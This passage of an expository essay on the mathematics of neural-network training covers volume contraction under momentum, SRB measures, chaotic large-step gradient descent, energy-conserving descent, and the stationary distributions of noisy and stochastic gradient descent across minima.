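Without the friction term $-rp$, this motion would preserve volume in the space of weights and momenta. Friction adds $-r$ to the flow's divergence for each weight, so with $n$ weights the volume shrinks as $e^{-nrt}$. The rate is the same everywhere, whatever the shape of the loss.

The usual algorithm multiplies the old velocity by a number $\beta$ before adding the new gradient, so each step multiplies volume by exactly $\beta^n$, where $n$ is the number of weights. With $\beta=0.9$ and a million weights, a single step shrinks volume by a factor of more than $10^{45,000}$.

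Momentum does not supply the missing measure either. Burghoff, Monells and Gottschalk (2023), in *Who breaks early, looses*, explain that friction reduces the total energy (the loss plus the kinetic energy) until the weights come to rest. By the argument we used for the loss, an invariant probability measure must put all its probability on states with zero momentum and zero gradient. *Keep the Momentum* found no exactly conserved quantity for its ReLU network when training used momentum, so training no longer preserves the starting imbalances exactly. But every distribution over the minima, with the weights at rest, is still invariant.

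### Systems with friction that never stop

A pendulum that loses energy to friction can still move chaotically if a motor keeps pushing it. Its states approach an attractor, a set that nearby states move toward over time. If the motion keeps shrinking volume, the attractor has zero volume, so no measure with a density over the whole space can describe the long-run behaviour.

In the 1970s Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen identified what are now called Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) measures. Young (2002), in *What are SRB measures, and which dynamical systems have them?*, describes them as the invariant measures most compatible with volume when the motion does not preserve volume.

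A simple example is the map on the unit square that sends $(x,y)$ to $(2x,\,y/3)$ if $x$ is less than 1/2, and to $(2x-1,\,y/3+2/3)$ otherwise. Each half of the square becomes a strip with the full width and a third of the height, so the total area falls to 2/3. After $n$ steps there are $2^n$ strips, each of height $3^{-n}$, so their total area is $(2/3)^n$, which tends to zero.

The points remain spread out horizontally, however. The map doubles horizontal distances, but it keeps a uniform horizontal distribution uniform. The SRB measure gives each of the $2^n$ strips equal weight and spreads that weight evenly along the strip. From nearly every starting point, the trajectory spends half its time in the left half of the square, which matches the weight this measure gives that half. Other measures are invariant too, such as the one that puts all its weight on the fixed point (0, 0), but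 the set of starting points that end up there has zero area.

The general definition requires the system to be chaotic, meaning that under the measure nearly all states have at least one direction in which small differences grow exponentially. The average rate of growth is called the Lyapunov exponent. The measure must also be absolutely continuous along the stretching directions (horizontal in the example), though it is usually concentrated on a set of zero size in the shrinking ones.

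SRB measures count as privileged because they describe the long-run behavior of ordinary starting states. If an SRB measure is ergodic and no direction is neutral between stretching and shrinking, then time averages agree with the measure for a set of starting states with positive volume. Young calls any measure with this property physical. If an Axiom A attractor, on which the stretching and shrinking are uniform, doesn't split into separate pieces, it has exactly one SRB measure. That measure gives the right time averages for nearly every starting state nearby. It is also the limit we get by adding a little random noise to the motion and then reducing the noise to zero.

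As with gases, this defence relies on volume to define "nearly every start", but that matters less when programmers draw the starting weights from a distribution with a density. If training had a single SRB measure that attracted nearly every start, most starting distributions would lead to the same long-run odds.

It is hard to prove that a particular system has such a measure. The Hénon map sends $(x,y)$ to $(1-cx^2+y,\,dx)$ and multiplies areas by $|d|$ at each step. Mathematicians constructed SRB measures for it, for certain values of $c$ and $d$, only in the early 1990s. *Hyperbolic SRB measures and the leaf condition* (2019) cites an example by Hu and Young showing that even systems that stretch almost uniformly can lack an SRB measure.

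Gradient flow has no SRB measure, because its invariant measures are concentrated on fixed points. An isolated minimum has a physical measure, since all starting points in its basin converge to it. When the minima form a curve, a minimum may not have one. In the two-weight network, only starting points with one particular imbalance reach a given minimum, and they form a set of zero area.

### Chaos that ends at a minimum

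Actual gradient descent takes finite steps, which do not conserve the imbalance exactly. In the two-weight network, each step multiplies it by

$1-\eta^2(ab-1)^2$

With small steps this factor is very close to 1, but with $\eta=0.45$, a run from (2, 0.1) reduces the imbalance from 3.99 to 2.81 and ends near (1.77, 0.57) instead of (2.06, 0.49).

A run with steps this large could not have settled at (2.06, 0.49). The sharpness of a minimum is the greatest upward curvature of the loss there, which for this network equals $a^2+b^2$. If the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, a run that starts very near the minimum overshoots it and lands further away on the other side. Here $2/\eta$ is 4.44, while the sharpness at (2.06, 0.49) is 4.46. Large steps therefore rule out the sharper minima for nearly all starts, but a stretch of flatter minima remains, and every distribution over that stretch is invariant.

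Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, analysed this loss and versions of it with more weights. For almost every start, they found the exact critical step size, below which a run converges to a minimum and above which it doesn't. The critical size is about 0.85 for a start at (2, 0.1). Close to the critical size, the end point is extremely sensitive to the start. For a fixed step size $\eta$, every neighbourhood of the boundary of the converging region contains a positive volume of starts that lead to minima in each range of sharpness up to $2/\eta$.

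This resembles the roulette wheel, but for the wheel we know what share of every small range of speeds leads to red. Liang and Montúfar prove only that each range of sharpness gets some share of the starts. They leave open what distribution over minima a given distribution of starts produces, and whether it is ever uniform or predictably concentrated. Their result also concerns starts near a boundary, and most starts may be far from it.

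Weight decay makes the two-weight network less predictable when the steps are large, although it made gradient flow more predictable. The boundary between starting weights that converge and those that don't becomes a fractal. Some points on this boundary have starting weights arbitrarily close to them that lead to one minimum and others that lead to the other.

Liang and Montúfar also trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of small photographs. For moderately large steps, the final sharpness was predictably close to $2/\eta$. For still larger steps, it varied over nearly all values below $2/\eta$, and small changes in the step size changed it. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) measured positive Lyapunov exponents at large step sizes in a network with 83 weights. The chaos in that network is temporary, so it can make the end point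 hard to predict, but a run that eventually stops has no chaotic long-run motion for an SRB measure to describe.

### Chaos that never settles

A lasting measure requires motion that continues. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, studied losses that consist of a smooth large-scale shape $f_0$ with very fine ripples on top. If the steps are much longer than the ripples are wide, each step lands at an almost arbitrary place on a ripple, and the ripple's slope acts like a random push. The weights then never settle. Over time they approximately follow the density

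$\rho(w)\propto\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{2f_0(w)}{\eta\sigma^2}\right)$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ripples' slope. For a bowl $f_0=w^2/2$ with ripples of variance 1/2 and steps of size 0.1, this is a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Nobody has added any randomness, but the process appears to have a smooth distribution of its own that doesn't depend on the start.

Kong and Tao prove that one-dimensional gradient descent becomes chaotic under suitable conditions, but they assume that it has an invariant distribution with a density. They construct losses for which no such distribution exists, even though the weights stay bounded. Their evidence that different starting points lead to the same distribution is numerical, and they note that the long-run statistics need not be unique if $f_0$ has several valleys. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, whose losses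 are not simple bowls. In a small two-layer network, they observed similar irregular motion with a step size of 0.02, while a step size of 0.0005 led to an ordinary minimum.

More recent work has not closed this gap for large networks. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026), which studies a variant of gradient descent, still cites Kong and Tao's losses with ripples and Liang and Montúfar's factorization problems as proven cases of chaos.

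Some realistic training runs appear never to reach a minimum. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained an image classifier on ImageNet (over a million photographs) and a language model on text from Wikipedia. The training loss levelled off, but the gradient did not approach zero. Extending one image run from 90 to 300 passes through the data did not change this. On a smaller image data set, which the network could fit almost perfectly, the gradient did go to zero.

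To explain the levelling off, Zhang and colleagues considered the share of time a run spends in each region of parameter space. They proved that, under certain conditions on the starting weights, this distribution becomes approximately invariant, so the average change in loss per step tends to zero. But they didn't prove that two runs produce the same distribution, and they explicitly avoid claiming that training has a single global one. These runs also used random batches, so chaos may not be why the weights kept moving.

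In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) do not expect a unique ergodic measure over weights, so they suggest looking at what networks compute instead. They assume that a run's time-averaged loss on any given example tends to the same value from almost every starting point. As evidence, they trained four copies of an image classifier from different starting weights. The weights followed very different paths, but the copies' test accuracy settled into the same distribution. If the assumption holds, training could fix the statistics of some behaviours without fixing a measure over weights. Accuracy is a coarse statistic, though, because equally accurate networks can make mistakes on different inputs.

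## Energy-conserving training: an optimizer that preserves the Liouville measure

Ordinary gradient descent shrinks volume in parameter space, but training doesn't have to. In *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI*, De Luca and Silverstein (2022) designed an algorithm in which the weights obey Hamilton's equations and move without friction, so Liouville's theorem applies to them as it does to a gas. They call this energy-conserving descent (ECD) and derive a formula for how often it should end in one minimum rather than another.

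### Slowing down without friction

A ball that rolls without friction is fastest at the bottom of a valley, so it never settles there. ECD has to make the weights slowest where the loss is lowest. De Luca and Silverstein do this with a law of motion from relativistic physics that has a speed limit, and they make the limit depend on the loss. Let $V(w)=L(w)-L_0$, where $L_0$ is a guess at the lowest achievable loss, often zero. The Hamiltonian is

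$H(w,p)=\sqrt{V(w)\,\big(V(w)+\lVert p\rVert^2\big)}$

If $E$ is its constant value, Hamilton's equations become

$\dot w=\dfrac{V}{E}\,p,\qquad \dot p=-\dfrac12\left(\dfrac{E}{V}+\dfrac{V}{E}\right)\nabla L$

The weights therefore always move more slowly than $\sqrt V$, so their speed is below 0.1 when $V$ is 0.01 and below 0.01 when $V$ is 0.0001.

The program follows this motion in steps of size $\eta$:

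$p_{\text{new}}=p-\dfrac{\eta}{2}\left(\dfrac{E}{V}+\dfrac{V}{E}\right)\nabla L(w),\qquad w_{\text{new}}=w+\eta\,\dfrac{V}{E}\,p_{\text{new}}$

The gradient first changes the momentum, and the weights then move in the direction of the new momentum by a distance that shrinks as $V$ shrinks. Unlike gradient descent, this rule uses the value of the loss as well as its slope. Finite steps let the energy drift, so the program rescales the momentum to restore the energy. De Luca and Silverstein acknowledge that the rescaling slightly changes the measure.

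Except from rare starting points, the weights can't come to rest at a poor local minimum, because they stay still only where $V$ is zero. But they can circle such a minimum forever if they have too little energy to cross the surrounding barrier. This happened in a test on a bumpy function of two variables until De Luca and Silverstein gave them more initial energy. Such a barrier cuts off part of the space, as the partition does in the box of gas.

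### The volume of a basin

At a given setting of the weights, the energy fixes the size of the momentum but not its direction. With $n$ weights, the possible momenta form a sphere whose area is proportional to $\lVert p\rVert^{n-1}$. As for the gas, we also have to allow for the thickness of a thin shell of energies, which here means dividing by the speed of the weights. The density over weights is therefore

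$\rho(w)\propto\dfrac{\lVert p\rVert^{n-1}}{\lVert\dot w\rVert}\approx\dfrac{E^{n-1}}{V(w)^{n/2}}\quad\text{when }V\ll E$

Low-loss regions get a high density because the momentum there is large and the weights move slowly.

Suppose a minimum lies at the bottom of a bowl where $V$ has the value $V_{\min}$, and let $k_1,\dots,k_n$ be the curvatures of the loss along the bowl's axes. Adding up the density over the bowl, as far as some fixed loss, gives

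$\text{Vol}\propto\dfrac{\log(1/V_{\min})}{\sqrt{k_1k_2\cdots k_n}}$

when $V_{\min}$ is small. Flat bowls have more volume than sharp ones, and cutting one curvature to a quarter doubles the volume. Deeper bowls also have more. If $V_{\min}$ is exactly zero the volume is infinite, but the ratio of two such volumes still has a finite limit.

### Why the algorithm needs bounces

These volumes give the probabilities only if the motion is mixing, in the sense used for gases, and gets close to its long-run proportions before training stops.

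De Luca and Silverstein could not assume this, so they added random bounces. The program keeps the size of the momentum but randomizes its direction at set intervals, or when the loss has not reached a new low for some time. They took the idea from billiards like the one that Sinai proved ergodic. A bounce conserves energy and makes every direction equally likely, so it leaves the Liouville measure unchanged.

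The one-dimensional case shows why some versions of ECD need this help. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent*, analyse a version whose energy is entirely kinetic. If $L_0$ is below the true minimum, a single weight that starts moving right keeps moving right forever, over any barrier. It visits each valley at most once, so its long-run behaviour does not depend on the valleys' volumes. Random reversals of direction let it return to valleys it has already passed.

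Bounces do not guarantee fast mixing. De Luca and Silverstein give the example of a box with a tiny hole that leads to a much larger space. Most of the volume is outside, but a particle may take arbitrarily long to reach the hole. The example seems relevant to large networks, where small differences in shape produce enormous differences in volume. With a million weights, a bowl that is 0.1 percent wider in every direction has about $10^{434}$ times the volume, but that doesn't make it easy to reach. De Luca and Silverstein have no general proof, but they think the comparison is too pessimistic because the slope of the loss pushes the weights towards minima and the speed limit lets them cross high-loss regions quickly.

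### A test with two basins

They tested the formula on a function of two variables with two equally deep minima. The curvature in every direction is 0.864 at one minimum and 1.664 at the other. The flatter basin should therefore have $1.664/0.864\approx1.93$ times the volume of the sharper one and attract about 66 percent of runs.

The motion did not mix without bounces. De Luca and Silverstein made 1,000 runs with bounces from a single starting point, and the ratio of runs ending in the two basins was within about 11 percent of the formula's prediction. Even with perfect mixing, a ratio estimated from 1,000 runs would have a chance error of about 7 percent, so the result agrees with the formula reasonably well.

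The experiment is evidence that bounces can produce approximate mixing in two dimensions, but not that the density has the form $V^{-n/2}$. Because the two minima are equally deep, the region below any given low loss is 1.93 times as large around the flatter one, so any density that depends only on the loss would give the same ratio.

De Luca and Silverstein also trained networks to classify images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ECD's mean test accuracy over 60 runs was 99.18 percent, compared with 99.17 percent for SGD. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 92.43 percent over 16 runs, compared with 92.63 percent for SGD. ECD can evidently train ordinary small networks, but these experiments measured accuracy, not the distribution over solutions, and equally accurate networks could lie in basins of very different volume.

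Another experiment, closer to the question, used ECD to train a network with about 120,000 weights to solve a differential equation with two known solutions. Across hundreds of runs, ECD found both. In a smaller set of 12 runs, where the training points kept changing, 11 found one solution and 1 found the other. These results could not be compared with a predicted ratio, because the formula requires knowing the shapes of the basins.

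### A measure the designer can tune

De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, simplified the algorithm. In one version the update is

$p_{\text{new}}=p-\dfrac{\eta\,\alpha\,\nabla L(w)}{L(w)-L_0},\qquad w_{\text{new}}=w+\dfrac{2\eta\,p_{\text{new}}}{\lVert p_{\text{new}}\rVert^2}$

The first part shifts the momenta by an amount that depends only on the weights, and the second shifts the weights by an amount that depends only on the momenta. Each shift can shear a region of phase space, as free motion turned a square into a parallelogram, but neither changes the region's volume. If the program uses all the training data at every step, it therefore preserves volume exactly, as a gas does, even with finite steps. With random batches, the loss function keeps changing, so the program again rescales the momentum to hold the energy fixed,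 and the rescaling does not preserve volume exactly. The program also applies a small random rotation to the momentum after every step, in place of the occasional large bounces.

The new number $\alpha$ controls how strongly the measure concentrates at low loss. The density is now

$\rho(w)\propto\big(L(w)-L_0\big)^{-\alpha n/2}$

and the designer chooses both $\alpha$ and $L_0$. De Luca, Nachman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference*, call this a "tuneable measure on parameter space".

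Suppose a network has two weights and its loss has two bowls. The flat bowl has a minimum loss of 1 and a curvature of 1 in both directions. The sharp bowl is deeper, with a minimum loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 4 in both directions. If we treat both bowls as exactly quadratic and set $L_0=0$, the sharp bowl's measure is $2^{\alpha-1}/4$ times the flat bowl's. The flat bowl therefore gets two-thirds of the probability when $\alpha=2$, but the sharp bowl gets two-thirds when $\alpha=4$. If we keep $\alpha=4$ and lower $L_0$ to $-1$, the flat bowl gets about 63 percent.

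For the same network and loss, a different Hamiltonian can change the odds even more. Ordinary frictionless motion, with energy $\lVert p\rVert^2/2m+V$, obeys Liouville's theorem too, but its density over $n$ weights is proportional to $(E-V)^{(n-2)/2}$. With two weights, this density is uniform wherever the weights can go. The original ECD density with two weights is proportional to $1/V$, so a point with $V=0.01$ gets a hundred times the density of a point with $V=1$.

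Physicists have to discover a gas's Hamiltonian, but the optimizer's designer chooses the Hamiltonian and thereby chooses the measure. The choice still has more substance than the one between length and area in the cube factory, because it changes how the weights move, and repeated runs can test the predicted odds. But odds derived for one Hamiltonian don't directly apply to a network trained with another, or with SGD.

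In their 2025 guidelines, De Luca and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ roughly proportional to the square of the number of training steps and inversely proportional to the network's width. Their experiments use values from about 1,600 to a million. Because the recommended $\alpha$ depends on these practical matters, someone who plans a longer run would choose a different measure.

This choice can affect what a network does on new inputs. When De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein trained image classifiers with values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 4, higher values always lowered the training loss, but test accuracy improved up to $\alpha=2.5$ and then got worse. When they averaged the weights from the later part of each run, $\alpha=1$ gave the best accuracy.

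### Minima that form a curve

The volume formula assumes that each minimum is isolated, but in the network that multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $a$, the minima form the curve $ab=1$. Unlike gradient flow, ECD determines how to weight parts of this curve against one another. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ changes neither the loss nor the area of a region, so the stretch with $a$ between 1 and 2 has the same measure as the stretch between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8.

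There are infinitely many such stretches, so the total measure is infinite and we can't turn it into a probability measure. Adding a penalty on large weights to the loss makes the total finite if $\alpha$ is greater than 1. The odds then also depend on the size of the penalty, which is another choice the designer has to make.

### Mixing in larger networks

The largest network trained with ECD appears to be a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which is tiny compared with current commercial models. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, trained it on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that the network's design can interfere with mixing.

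GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that computes how much each token draws on the others by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. The comparison depends only on the lengths of these lists and the angles between them, so rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change the output. The same is true of another pair of weight matrices in each unit. Each of these symmetries gives the ideal motion a conserved quantity, similar to angular momentum. These quantities confine a run to part of the energy surface, just as the conserved energy of each molecule confines an ideal gas. Random rotations of the momentum would remove the confinement, but they also build up angular momentum, which takes energy away from motion that could lower the loss.

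Silverstein and colleagues broke the symmetry by adding random numbers to the queries and to another part of the calculation. This reduced ECD's average loss on new text over four seeds from 3.88 to 3.39, close to the 3.38 that the widely used optimizer AdamW reached without the change. With a more common type of neuron, ECD reached 3.17 without the change, and breaking the symmetry improved this by only about 0.03. They measured loss and performance on logic puzzles, but did not test whether runs reached different solutions in proportion to the solutions' volumes. The standard design also has the problem of infinite volume, because doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the output unchanged, and the ECD runs did not penalize large weights.

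The 2025 experiments show how results varied with the starting weights, but only in small networks. De Luca and colleagues trained ten networks from random starts to estimate ratios of probabilities in particle physics. ECD's average error was 0.00148, compared with 0.00259 for the standard optimizer Adam after tuning. The standard deviation between networks was similar, at 0.00029 for ECD and 0.00027 for Adam. ECD's lower error doesn't show that its results had stopped depending on the starting weights.

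De Luca and colleagues say they cannot calculate the mixing time in advance for an arbitrary loss. Sun and colleagues proved that, with random reversals, the expected time for one weight to cross between two valleys can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the barrier's height. They leave mixing times and higher dimensions to later work. Testing for mixing in a large network would require starting many runs from very different weights and checking whether they reach the same kinds of solution in the same proportions.

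## Noisy gradient descent and its long-run distribution

Noiseless gradient flow leaves every distribution over the minima of the loss unchanged, so it can't favour one distribution over another. Adding noise can lead to a particular distribution because it keeps the weights moving after they reach a minimum. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, training has a single stationary distribution, which further training leaves unchanged, and we can derive a formula for it. The noise in SGD comes from random batches of data and is much stronger in some directions than in others, which leads to a different stationary distribution. That distribution may favour a minimum with a higher loss over one with a lower loss, and training may stop long before the distribution of the weights gets close to it.

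### Equal noise in every direction

Suppose we add a small random push to every step of gradient descent. The pushes follow a bell curve that has the same width in every direction and at every point of parameter space. As the steps become very small, the motion approaches Langevin dynamics, which physicists use to describe a particle suspended in a liquid:

$dw=-\nabla L(w)\,dt+\sqrt{2D}\,dB$

Here $dB$ stands for the random pushes during a very short time $dt$, and $D$ is the strength of the noise. If the gradient at each step has a random error of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then $D=\eta\sigma^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

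To find the long-run distribution, we follow a very large number of runs at once and write $\rho(w,t)$ for their density. The slope of the loss carries runs downhill, which produces a flow of $-\rho\nabla L$. The random pushes carry more runs out of crowded regions than into them, which produces a flow of $-D\nabla\rho$. The density at a point falls when more runs flow out than in, so

$\dfrac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho\nabla L+D\nabla\rho\big)$

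This is the Fokker–Planck equation. The density stays constant if the two flows cancel everywhere, which means $\nabla\rho/\rho=-\nabla L/D$. The left side is the gradient of $\log\rho$, so

$\rho(w)=\dfrac1Z\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{L(w)}{D}\right)$

where $Z$ makes the total probability 1. This is the Gibbs distribution, with $D$ in the role of temperature. When the two flows cancel everywhere, as many runs cross from one region to a neighbouring one as cross back, a condition called detailed balance.

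No other density is stationary. To see this, let $\rho^*$ be the Gibbs density and measure how far $\rho$ is from it by $K=\int\rho\log(\rho/\rho^*)\,dw$, which is zero only when the two are equal. The Fokker–Planck equation gives

$\dfrac{dK}{dt}=-D\displaystyle\int\rho\,\Big\lVert\nabla\log\frac{\rho}{\rho^*}\Big\rVert^2dw$

so $K$ keeps falling until $\rho$ equals $\rho^*$. The same kind of argument left gradient flow with a choice among the minima, but here it leaves none.

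The Gibbs distribution favours flat wells over sharp ones, as energy-conserving descent does, and it strongly favours deep ones. With $D=0.1$, a well that is 0.5 deeper than another of the same shape is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable.

Where the loss is constant, the Gibbs density is uniform with respect to ordinary volume in parameter space. As with energy-conserving descent, this volume measure comes from the design of the algorithm. If a programmer stores a weight as the square of another number and adds equal noise to that number instead of to the weight, the weight has a different long-run distribution.

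The formula also requires a finite total over all weights, and for the two-weight network the total is again infinite. Runs with equal noise therefore wander along the curve $ab=1$ forever, and their distribution never settles.

### The noise from random batches

In SGD the noise comes from differences between training examples. Let $\ell_k$ be the loss on example $k$ out of $N$. The random error in the gradient from one randomly chosen example has the covariance matrix

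$C(w)=\dfrac1N\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^N\nabla\ell_k\nabla\ell_k^{\top}-\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}$

and averaging over a batch of $S$ examples divides this by $S$. The noise is strong in directions where examples disagree about how to change the weights and absent where they agree. It also varies from place to place. If the network fits every example perfectly, each $\nabla\ell_k$ is zero and the noise vanishes.

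Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, measured this matrix for small image classifiers. They found that, ignoring near-zero values, the noise occupied only 0.3 to 2 percent of the available dimensions. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, argue that the noise approaches a bell curve as batches get larger. But a bell curve can still be much wider in some directions than in others, so this doesn't restore the Gibbs distribution.

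Unequal noise can make the weights circulate. Suppose the loss is bowl-shaped, $L=(x^2+3y^2)/2$, and the noise always pushes $x$ and $y$ by the same amount. Several pushes in the same direction might move the weights from the minimum to $(c,c)$. The bowl is steeper in the $y$ direction, so $y$ returns to zero faster than $x$, and the weights come back close to the $x$ axis, completing a clockwise loop. Pushes towards $(-c,-c)$ also produce a clockwise loop. Detailed balance therefore fails, because the weights go around clockwise more often than anticlockwise.

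The bowl still has a stationary distribution, but the loss alone doesn't determine it. If the noise in each variable has strength $D$, the variances of $x$ and $y$ are $D$ and $D/3$, the same as for independent noise of that strength. But $x$ and $y$ have a correlation of about 0.87, whereas under the Gibbs distribution they would be uncorrelated.

Chaudhari and Soatto write the stationary density in the general case as $\exp(-\Phi/D)$, with $D=\eta/(2S)$. They prove that $\Phi$ equals the loss, up to a choice of units, exactly when the noise is equal in all directions. Their proof assumes that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the circulating part of the motion neither creates nor removes density.

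They also looked for circulation in a real network, which they trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. After discarding the first 1,000 passes, they found slow, regular components in the motion of the weights and very long-lasting correlations. This fits their theory, but it is weak evidence of circulation because slow drift along a flat valley could also produce such correlations.

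### Two wells with different noise

Noise that varies from place to place can change the odds even without circulation. Take a network with one weight, and let the noise strength $D(w)$ depend on the weight. The size of each push depends on where the step starts, and the flow that the noise produces is then $-(D\rho)'$. Setting the total flow to zero gives $(D\rho)'=-\rho L'$, and therefore

$\rho(w)\propto\dfrac{1}{D(w)}\exp\!\left(-\displaystyle\int\frac{L'(w)}{D(w)}\,dw\right)$

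Suppose the loss has two wells of the same shape, separated by a barrier of height 1. The noise strength is 0.1 in the left well and 0.2 in the right one, and it changes at the top of the barrier. If we start the integral there, it is $-1/0.1=-10$ at the bottom of the left well and $-1/0.2=-5$ at the bottom of the right. The densities at the two bottoms are therefore in the ratio

$\dfrac{e^{10}/0.1}{e^{5}/0.2}=2e^5\approx297$

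Weights in the left well also stay closer to the bottom. If we treat the wells as parabolas, the width of each peak is proportional to $\sqrt D$, so the left peak is $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$ times as wide as the right one. The left well therefore holds about $297\times0.71\approx210$ times the probability of the right one, or 99.5 percent of the total. With equal noise, each well would hold half.

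This is because the weights escape from the noisier well much more often than from the quieter one, so crossings in the two directions can balance only if far more runs are in the quieter well.

The quieter well can hold most of the probability even if its loss is higher. If we raise its floor by 0.4 and keep the curvature at the bottom the same, it still gets about 79 percent. Reducing the step size makes the probabilities of the original two wells more unequal. Halving it halves both noise strengths and raises the ratio of the probabilities from 210 to about 31,000.

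Counting solutions by volume would miss all this, because the two original wells have the same volume and the same loss. They differ in how much the gradient varies across training examples, which we would have to measure at each well.

### Which minima SGD favours

With many weights there is usually no formula for the stationary density, but mathematicians can estimate its largest factors. Hu, Zhu and colleagues argued in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019) that when the steps are small, SGD settles at the lowest point of a function they call the quasi-potential. This point can differ from the lowest point of the loss if the loss has several wells and the noise is unequal.

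Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, proved a general result without first replacing the discrete steps of SGD by a continuous motion. Their method assigns a cost to every path through parameter space. For bell-curve noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the cost of a path $\gamma$ is

$\displaystyle\int\frac{\lVert\dot\gamma+\nabla L(\gamma)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt$

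The probability that SGD follows a path $\gamma$ is roughly $e^{-c/\eta}$, where $c$ depends on the path and $\eta$ is the step size. A path that follows the gradient flow downhill has $c=0$, because $\dot\gamma=-\nabla L$ along it. Retracing the same path uphill makes $c$ equal to $2/\sigma^2$ times the rise in loss, so climbs are extremely rare when $\eta$ is small.

Now group the points with zero gradient into connected sets. The energy $E_i$ of set $i$ is the smallest total cost of a network of routes that leads from every other set to $i$. The main theorem says that, for small steps, any distribution that SGD leaves unchanged gives the neighbourhood of set $i$ a probability of about

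$\mu_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{E_i}{\eta}\right)$

This resembles the Gibbs distribution, with the step size as temperature and $E_i$ in place of the loss. Azizian and colleagues also prove that SGD spends an exponentially small share of its time away from points of zero gradient, and that every saddle or maximum is exponentially less likely than at least one minimum.

In the two-well example, each well's energy measures how hard it is to leave the other well. Divided by the step size, the two energies are 5 and 10, so the theorem gives a probability ratio of about $e^5$, or 148. This ratio favours the correct well but omits a factor of 1.4, because the theorem determines probabilities only up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\eta}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like if the steps are small enough.

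If the noise is Gaussian and equal everywhere, $E_i$ is $2/\sigma^2$ times the loss, which gives the ordinary Gibbs odds. Otherwise, the most visited set may not contain the global minimum of the loss. Azizian and colleagues also consider noise that grows in proportion to the loss, which Mori and colleagues had earlier found in experiments on deep networks. In that case, their bound depends on the depth of a minimum only through a logarithm, so flatness matters more.

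These theorems come closer than Liouville's theorem to singling out one measure. If several distributions are invariant, they must all give nearly the same odds on this exponential scale. But the proof requires some noise in every direction at every point. A network trained on $N$ examples can't meet this condition if it has more than $N$ weights, because the differences between the $N$ examples' gradients span fewer than $N$ dimensions. The proof also requires the loss to grow without limit far from the origin, which usually means adding weight decay.

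The odds also apply only to whole connected sets of minima, and don't determine where in a set the weights will be. For the network with output $a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$ and a single training example, all the zero-loss settings form one connected surface, but their outputs on the input $(1,0)$ can be 0.8, 0.5 or any other number. Even if the theorem applied to this network, it wouldn't give the odds of these outputs.

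### How long it takes

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimated the number of steps $\tau$ that SGD needs to get close to a global minimum of the loss. From a starting point $x$ the average is about

$\mathbb E[\tau]\approx\exp\!\left(\dfrac{E(x)}{\eta}\right)$

with matching upper and lower bounds. The number $E(x)$ depends on the hardest climb that SGD may have to make on the way, including climbs out of wells that are not on the direct route.

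They illustrate this with a loss that has two weights and three wells in a row. The global minimum is in the left well, the runs start in the middle one, and the right well is deeper than the middle one. Runs that go left reach the global minimum quickly. Some runs go right first, and they take so long to return that they dominate the average time to reach it. They did 500 runs at each of several step sizes $\eta$, and the average time grew with $1/\eta$ at close to the predicted rate.

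If every local minimum is also a global one, $E(x)$ is zero and the time grows more slowly than exponentially. Some very wide networks meet this condition, so SGD may reach zero training loss fairly quickly on them. But we can't infer from this how soon SGD visits the different global minima in their long-run proportions.

The time to reach a global minimum can be very different from the mixing time, which is how long a process takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. In the two-well example, the time to leave a well grows exponentially with the barrier height divided by $D$. The exponential factor is $e^5$, or 148, for the noisier well and $e^{10}$, or 22,000, for the quieter one. A large collection of runs gets close to the stationary distribution once those in the noisier well have had time to leave. A single run takes far longer to divide its time between the wells in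 the stationary proportions, because it has to cross in both directions many times. Halving the step size squares both factors, which raises the second to about 485 million.

### Drift along flat minima

SGD can also move between minima without climbing any barrier. In the two-weight network, the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ stays constant under gradient flow and determines where on the curve $ab=1$ a run ends. Random batches change the imbalance if the training data contain errors that the network can't fit.

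Let $g$ be the derivative of a batch's loss with respect to the product $ab$. One step changes $a$ to $a-\eta gb$ and $b$ to $b-\eta ga$, which multiplies the imbalance by $1-\eta^2g^2$, as in noiseless training with finite steps. When training uses all the data at every step, $g$ falls to zero at a minimum and the imbalance stops changing. With random batches, $g$ averages zero at a minimum but still varies between batches, so the average of $g^2$ is positive and the imbalance keeps shrinking. If $\eta=0.01$ and $g$ has a variance of 1, the imbalance halves about every 6,900 steps.

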